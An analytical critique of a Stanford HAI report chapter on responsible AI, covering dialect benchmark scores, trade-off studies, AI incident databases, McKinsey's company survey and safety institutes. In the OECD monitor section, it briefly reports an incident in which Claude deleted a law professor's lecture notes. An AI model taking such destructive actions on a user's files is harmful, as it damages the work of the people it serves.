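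The Slovenian test, DIALECT-COPA, comes closer to measuring a gap because each model answers the same commonsense questions in standard Slovenian and in the Cerkno dialect. The questions use the Choice of Plausible Alternatives format, in which the model picks the more likely of two causes or effects. Random guessing gives about 50%, and eight of the 12 models in the chart scored between 49% and 58% in the dialect.

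The highlight describes several models as losing "close to half their accuracy", which understates the problem. Suppose a model guesses whenever it can't work out the answer. It will get half of those guesses right, so the share of questions it can really answer is twice its score minus 100%:

| Model | Standard score | Dialect score | Answered without guessing, standard | Answered without guessing, dialect |
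|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.8% | 88.6% | 99.6% | 77.2% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 90.0% | 53.2% | 80.0% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.0% | 53.6% | 74.0% | 7.2% |

On this estimate, Mistral Medium 3.1 and Llama 3.3 lost at least nine-tenths of their ability to answer the questions. GPT-5 lost less than a quarter, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the model. Results from one dialect don't show how models handle others, but they are a good reason to test dialects separately.

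### Does improving one property harm another?

In the chapter's last highlight, Stanford HAI claims that training techniques aimed at one dimension of responsible AI "consistently degraded others". It bases this on three studies, only two of which tested such techniques.

Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers on four sets of face images. They tried to improve fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness one at a time, and measured the effect on the others:

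- **Privacy:** They used differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that nobody can easily identify an individual's data. It improved privacy on all four datasets but reduced fairness, explainability and accuracy. In some configurations, accuracy fell by up to 33 percentage points.
- **Fairness:** Their changes to training helped only on the dataset with the greatest demographic imbalance, but reduced explainability and robustness on all four.
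- **Robustness:** Training on more varied images also improved explainability and accuracy, with small losses in privacy and fairness.

No method improved all four properties, so the highlight is right that each had some drawback. But it omits that the robustness method brought two additional benefits and only minor losses. A developer could reasonably accept that trade-off, while a 33-point loss of accuracy could make a system useless.

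Wasif and colleagues (2025) studied federated learning, in which institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. They used four datasets, including brain scans of Alzheimer's patients and credit card fraud records. In the Alzheimer's test, stronger differential privacy, which protects data by adding noise, cut accuracy by 14.8 percentage points. Hospitals with less data were affected most. Their missed diagnoses rose by 21.4%, because the noise had a greater effect on their contributions. Two encryption-based methods kept fairness more stable but needed two to three times as much computing power. Institutions that had the computing power could therefore reduce the conflict between privacy and fairness by choosing one of these methods.

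In the third study, Cecchini and colleagues (2024) scored 11 existing language models on robustness, accuracy and avoidance of toxic language. GPT-4 led on robustness (0.91) and accuracy (0.67), while Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxicity (0.98). Mistral 7B did well on robustness but scored only 0.39 on avoiding toxicity. The study cannot show that improving one property harms another, because the models differ in size, training data and safety training, any of which could explain the rankings. To find a trade-off, researchers would need to change one property of a model and measure the effect on the others.

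The chapter's overview also gives "gains in safety reducing accuracy" as an example of a trade-off, but none of the three studies made a model safer and then measured its accuracy. The evidence for a trade-off is strongest for differential privacy, and it comes from image classifiers and shared models for specific tasks. It is still unknown whether the same trade-offs arise in general-purpose chatbots.

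## Incidents, company practice and policy

Test scores describe how models respond to questions that researchers choose. Stanford HAI uses incident databases and a survey of companies to show what happens once people use AI. Reported incidents have clearly increased, but the count doesn't measure how risky AI is to use. The survey's most worrying result comes from about 38 companies.

### How a news report becomes an incident

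The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection that began in 2020. Anyone can submit a news article or other public report. An editor checks whether an AI system caused harm or nearly did, then either gives the event a new incident number or adds the report to an existing incident. Fifty articles about one crash therefore count as one incident.

In Incident 1825, a self-driving bus hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, in November 2026. The source, a city notice, reported no injuries. In Incident 1824, a romance scam ring in Taiwan allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Each counts as one incident, so the total does not reflect how serious incidents are. Many entries rest on allegations, and their titles often include "reportedly" or "allegedly".

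The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* automatically collects news in many languages from the news service Event Registry and groups articles about the same event. An AI model then writes a summary and labels the event an incident if harm has happened, or a hazard if harm is only plausible.

The monitor's threshold for an incident is low. In November 2026 it counted Claude's deletion of a law professor's lecture notes, though the files were recoverable, and Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs as it outsourced work and adopted AI. It even counted a survey as an incident, because the survey found that some US workers had lost their jobs to AI and that their employers later asked them back.

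These differences explain why the OECD's numbers are so much larger. Stanford HAI reports 362 AIID incidents for 2025, or about 30 a month, and 435 OECD incidents for January 2026. The OECD monitor's monthly count was highest that January, but its six-month average of 326 is still about 11 times AIID's monthly rate.

Stanford HAI prefers AIID as its main source because the records are reliable and stable, and notes that both databases show a sharp rise. Their agreement is weaker evidence of growing harm than it seems, because both depend heavily on news coverage, and more reporting about AI would raise both counts even if harm stayed the same.

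### The yearly totals and their revisions

Reuel (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, gave a total of 123 incidents for 2023. Reuel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, gave 233 for 2024. (The 2023 edition used a different database, AIAAIC, so its totals do not belong in the same series.)

Totals for past years keep changing because AIID records the date of the event, and editors often add an event months or years later. The growth rate in each edition reveals which total it used for the year before:

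| Edition | Newest year | Total | Growth over the year before | Total used for the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2023 | 123 | 32.3% | about 93 |
| 2025 | 2024 | 233 | 56.4% | about 149 |
| 2026 | 2025 | 362 | 55% | 233 |

The 2025 edition revised the total for 2023 from 123 to about 149, an increase of 21%. The 2026 edition still gives 233 for 2024, which suggests nobody updated it.

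The growth rates of 56% for 2024 and 55% for 2025 are not comparable, because Reuel compared a new count with a revised one, whereas the 2026 figure compares two first counts. If first counts are used for every year, growth was 89% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. The other method is to compare each first count with the previous year's revised total. If late additions raised the 2024 total by 21%, as they did for 2023, it would be about 282, and growth in 2025 would be 28%, down from 56%. Growth therefore appears to have slowed by either method, although the total was still rising quickly.

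The total for 2025 is also out of date. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that AIID added between May and July 2026. At least 37 of them happened in 2025, which would bring that year's total to about 400. At least ten happened before that, including a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021.

### Incidents in 2026

AIID has been adding incidents faster in 2026. Its incident numbers, including those in the roundups by Atherton (2025) and Atherton (2026), give the following pace:

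| Period | Incidents added | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | 210 | about 60 |

AIID added 467 incidents between the end of January and mid-November. That number is not comparable with the 362 for 2025, because it includes many events from earlier years.

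The pace also depends on what the editors choose to research. After reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched local news for earlier cases that foreign media had missed. As a result, 15 of the 148 incidents from May to July concern Kosovo. Atherton warns against using such clusters to judge how often harm occurs in a place.

The Kosovo search also shows how much the database can miss. Stanford HAI cautions that AIID favors English-language media and prominent events, and may underrepresent less accessible regions. A similar search in another small country might find as many cases.

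### Why the count is not a rate of harm

Neither database measures how much people use AI, so their counts alone can't give a rate of harm. Incidents could rise whether AI was becoming safer or more dangerous. Suppose they rise by 55% in a year. If use of AI doubles over the same period, incidents per use fall by 22%, but if use grows by only 20%, they rise by 29%.

AIID added at least six incidents involving Waymo's robotaxis between May and July 2026. To judge whether the cars were becoming safer, a reader would also need to know how many miles they drove and how serious each incident was. Finding an equivalent to miles driven is harder for chatbots, because a conversation about a recipe carries less risk than one about suicide.

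AIID's editor told *TIME* (Booth, 2026) that greater scrutiny explains part of the rise in reported incidents. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though their number has grown. That share can fall without AI becoming safer if news about investment or new products grows faster than news about harm.

The databases are more useful for showing what kinds of harm people report. Cybernews found 346 AIID incidents for 2025, 179 of which involved deepfakes, according to TechRound (2026). Its total is lower than Stanford HAI's, probably because it consulted the database on a different date. In MIT's classification of AIID incidents, systems that generate images, voices or video similarly account for about half of recent cases. Fraud and scams grew as a share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by systems that were not capable or robust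 enough fell.

Many incidents happen because a system does what a criminal wants, so better scores on factuality tests would not prevent them.

### What companies report about incidents

The company survey could in principle capture incidents that the databases miss, because organizations report their own incidents, while the databases depend on journalists finding them. According to Stanford HAI, 8% of organizations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organizations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, and the share that rated their own response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%.

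McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) puts the size of the second survey at about 500 organizations, so 8% is about 40. The first survey had 759 respondents, and 8% of them is about 61. The chapter's percentages allow a closer estimate, since they match whole numbers of companies if 64 reported incidents in the first survey and 38 in the second:

| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
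| Companies with incidents | 64 | 38 |
| 1–2 incidents | 27 (42%) | 11 (29%) |
| 3–5 incidents | 19 (30%) | 19 (50%) |
| 6 or more incidents | 15 (23%) | 8 (21%) |
| Number unknown | 3 (5%) | 0 |
| "Excellent" response | 18 (28%) | 7 (18%) |
| "Good" response | 25 (39%) | 9 (24%) |

The number of companies with three to five incidents was the same in both surveys. Their share rose because the second survey was smaller and fewer companies reported one or two incidents. Among all respondents, the share with at least three incidents rose only from about 4.5% to 5.4%. This is weak support for Stanford HAI's statement that organizations reported an increase in incidents.

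The drop in "excellent" ratings, from 18 companies to 7, could easily be due to chance in groups this small. Combining the top two ratings gives better evidence that confidence fell. The share of companies that rated their response good or excellent fell from 67% to 42%, which chance is unlikely to explain. But the companies were rating their own work, so a lower rating could mean that they handled incidents worse or that they now expect more of themselves.

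### Policies, maturity and regulation

Companies report more formal work on responsible AI than a year earlier. The share without any responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11%, and the share with nobody in charge of AI governance fell from 9% to 5%. The share that gives existing risk and compliance departments the main responsibility rose from 13% to 19%, twice the gain for AI-specific governance roles.

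Having a written policy may change little. A quarter of respondents said their policies had reduced incidents, up from 17%, but the share of companies reporting incidents did not fall.

McKinsey also scores each company's responsible AI maturity from 1 to 4. At level 1 a company has developed basic practices, at level 2 it is integrating them, at level 3 all the necessary practices are in place, and at level 4 a comprehensive program is fully running. The average rose from 2.0 to 2.3, so the typical company is still integrating its practices. Asia-Pacific leads with 2.5, but the survey excludes China.

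McKinsey added a fifth area to the second survey, the control of AI agents, and only about a third of companies reached level 3 in it. If the second survey's average includes this area, the increase from 2.0 to 2.3 may understate progress in the original four.

McKinsey also found that companies spending at least $25 million on responsible AI had higher maturity and were more likely to profit from AI. This doesn't establish McKinsey's conclusion that the spending creates value, because spending rises sharply with company size, and large companies may have both more mature controls and more ways to profit from AI. McKinsey has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it advises companies on AI.

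Awareness of some risks rose, while awareness of others fell. Stanford HAI emphasizes inaccuracy, which 74% of respondents considered relevant, up from 60%, and cybersecurity, up from 66% to 72%. But concern about privacy fell from 60% to 54%, about explainability from 40% to 36%, and about fairness from 34% to 30%. The share of companies actively reducing fairness risks fell from 29% to 22%. Reuel's 2025 highlights gave different figures for the first survey, 64% for inaccuracy and 60% for cybersecurity. By those figures, concern about inaccuracy would have risen less and concern about cybersecurity more.

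The chapter's fourth highlight is that the rules influencing companies are shifting toward AI-specific frameworks and technical standards. The EU's data protection law, GDPR, remains the most cited influence, though it fell from 65% to 60%. The EU AI Act rose only from 41% to 43%, and the OECD's AI principles fell from 21% to 16%. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, scored 36% and the NIST framework 33%, but the first survey did not offer either as an answer, so their scores cannot show a shift.

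Earlier surveys do not extend these trends further back. In February and March 2024, Stanford researchers and Accenture surveyed about 1,000 organizations with revenue of at least $500 million, but they asked different questions about which risks mattered and which safeguards companies had adopted. Descriptions of the sample also differ. Reuel gives 20 countries and 19 industries, while *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) gives 20 industries and 19 regions.

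### Research

Six leading AI conferences accepted 1,521 papers on responsible AI in 2025, up 19% from 1,278. Security and safety was the largest topic, with 641 papers. It also added the most papers (120), and Stanford HAI calls it the fastest growing topic, though privacy and data governance grew faster in percentage terms (33% against 23%).

Responsible AI's share of papers at the four general conferences has stayed near 8% since 2019, so most of the increase there comes from the conferences accepting more papers overall.

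Papers from China rose from 322 to 812 in one year, while papers from the United States fell from 788 to 394. Stanford HAI considers this consistent with China's lead in AI publishing overall. That lead could explain a gradual change, but a reversal this large in one year is a reason to check how the team assigned papers to countries, especially since it also changed how it identified the papers.

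### National readiness and safety institutes

The chapter's country data mostly shows which governments have plans and institutions, and provides little evidence on whether those reduce harm. UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, which began in December 2022, reviews a country's laws, infrastructure and education. The United States, China and much of Western Europe have not taken part, but UNESCO designed it to help countries at an earlier stage, so their absence from the map is not a sign of poor preparation.

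The broader Global Index on Responsible AI draws on a survey of 1,862 questions and scores each country from 0 to 100. The United States and Canada scored highest on measures against bias. But the scores predate early 2025, when the US government revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, so the American score may be out of date.

The index is more informative about whether governments or other groups are acting. Groups outside government were working to protect languages and cultures in 39% of African countries, while 7% had government programs for this and 2% had legal frameworks. Stanford HAI cautions that low scores on the index can reflect limited resources or little use of AI.

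AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced models and advise on their risks. Stanford HAI lists working institutes in the UK, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel, and newer ones in India and France. The chapter uses an outdated name for the US institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. France's institute is INESIA, which the government created in January 2025, but the chapter instead names Current AI, a partnership that funds AI projects in the public interest.
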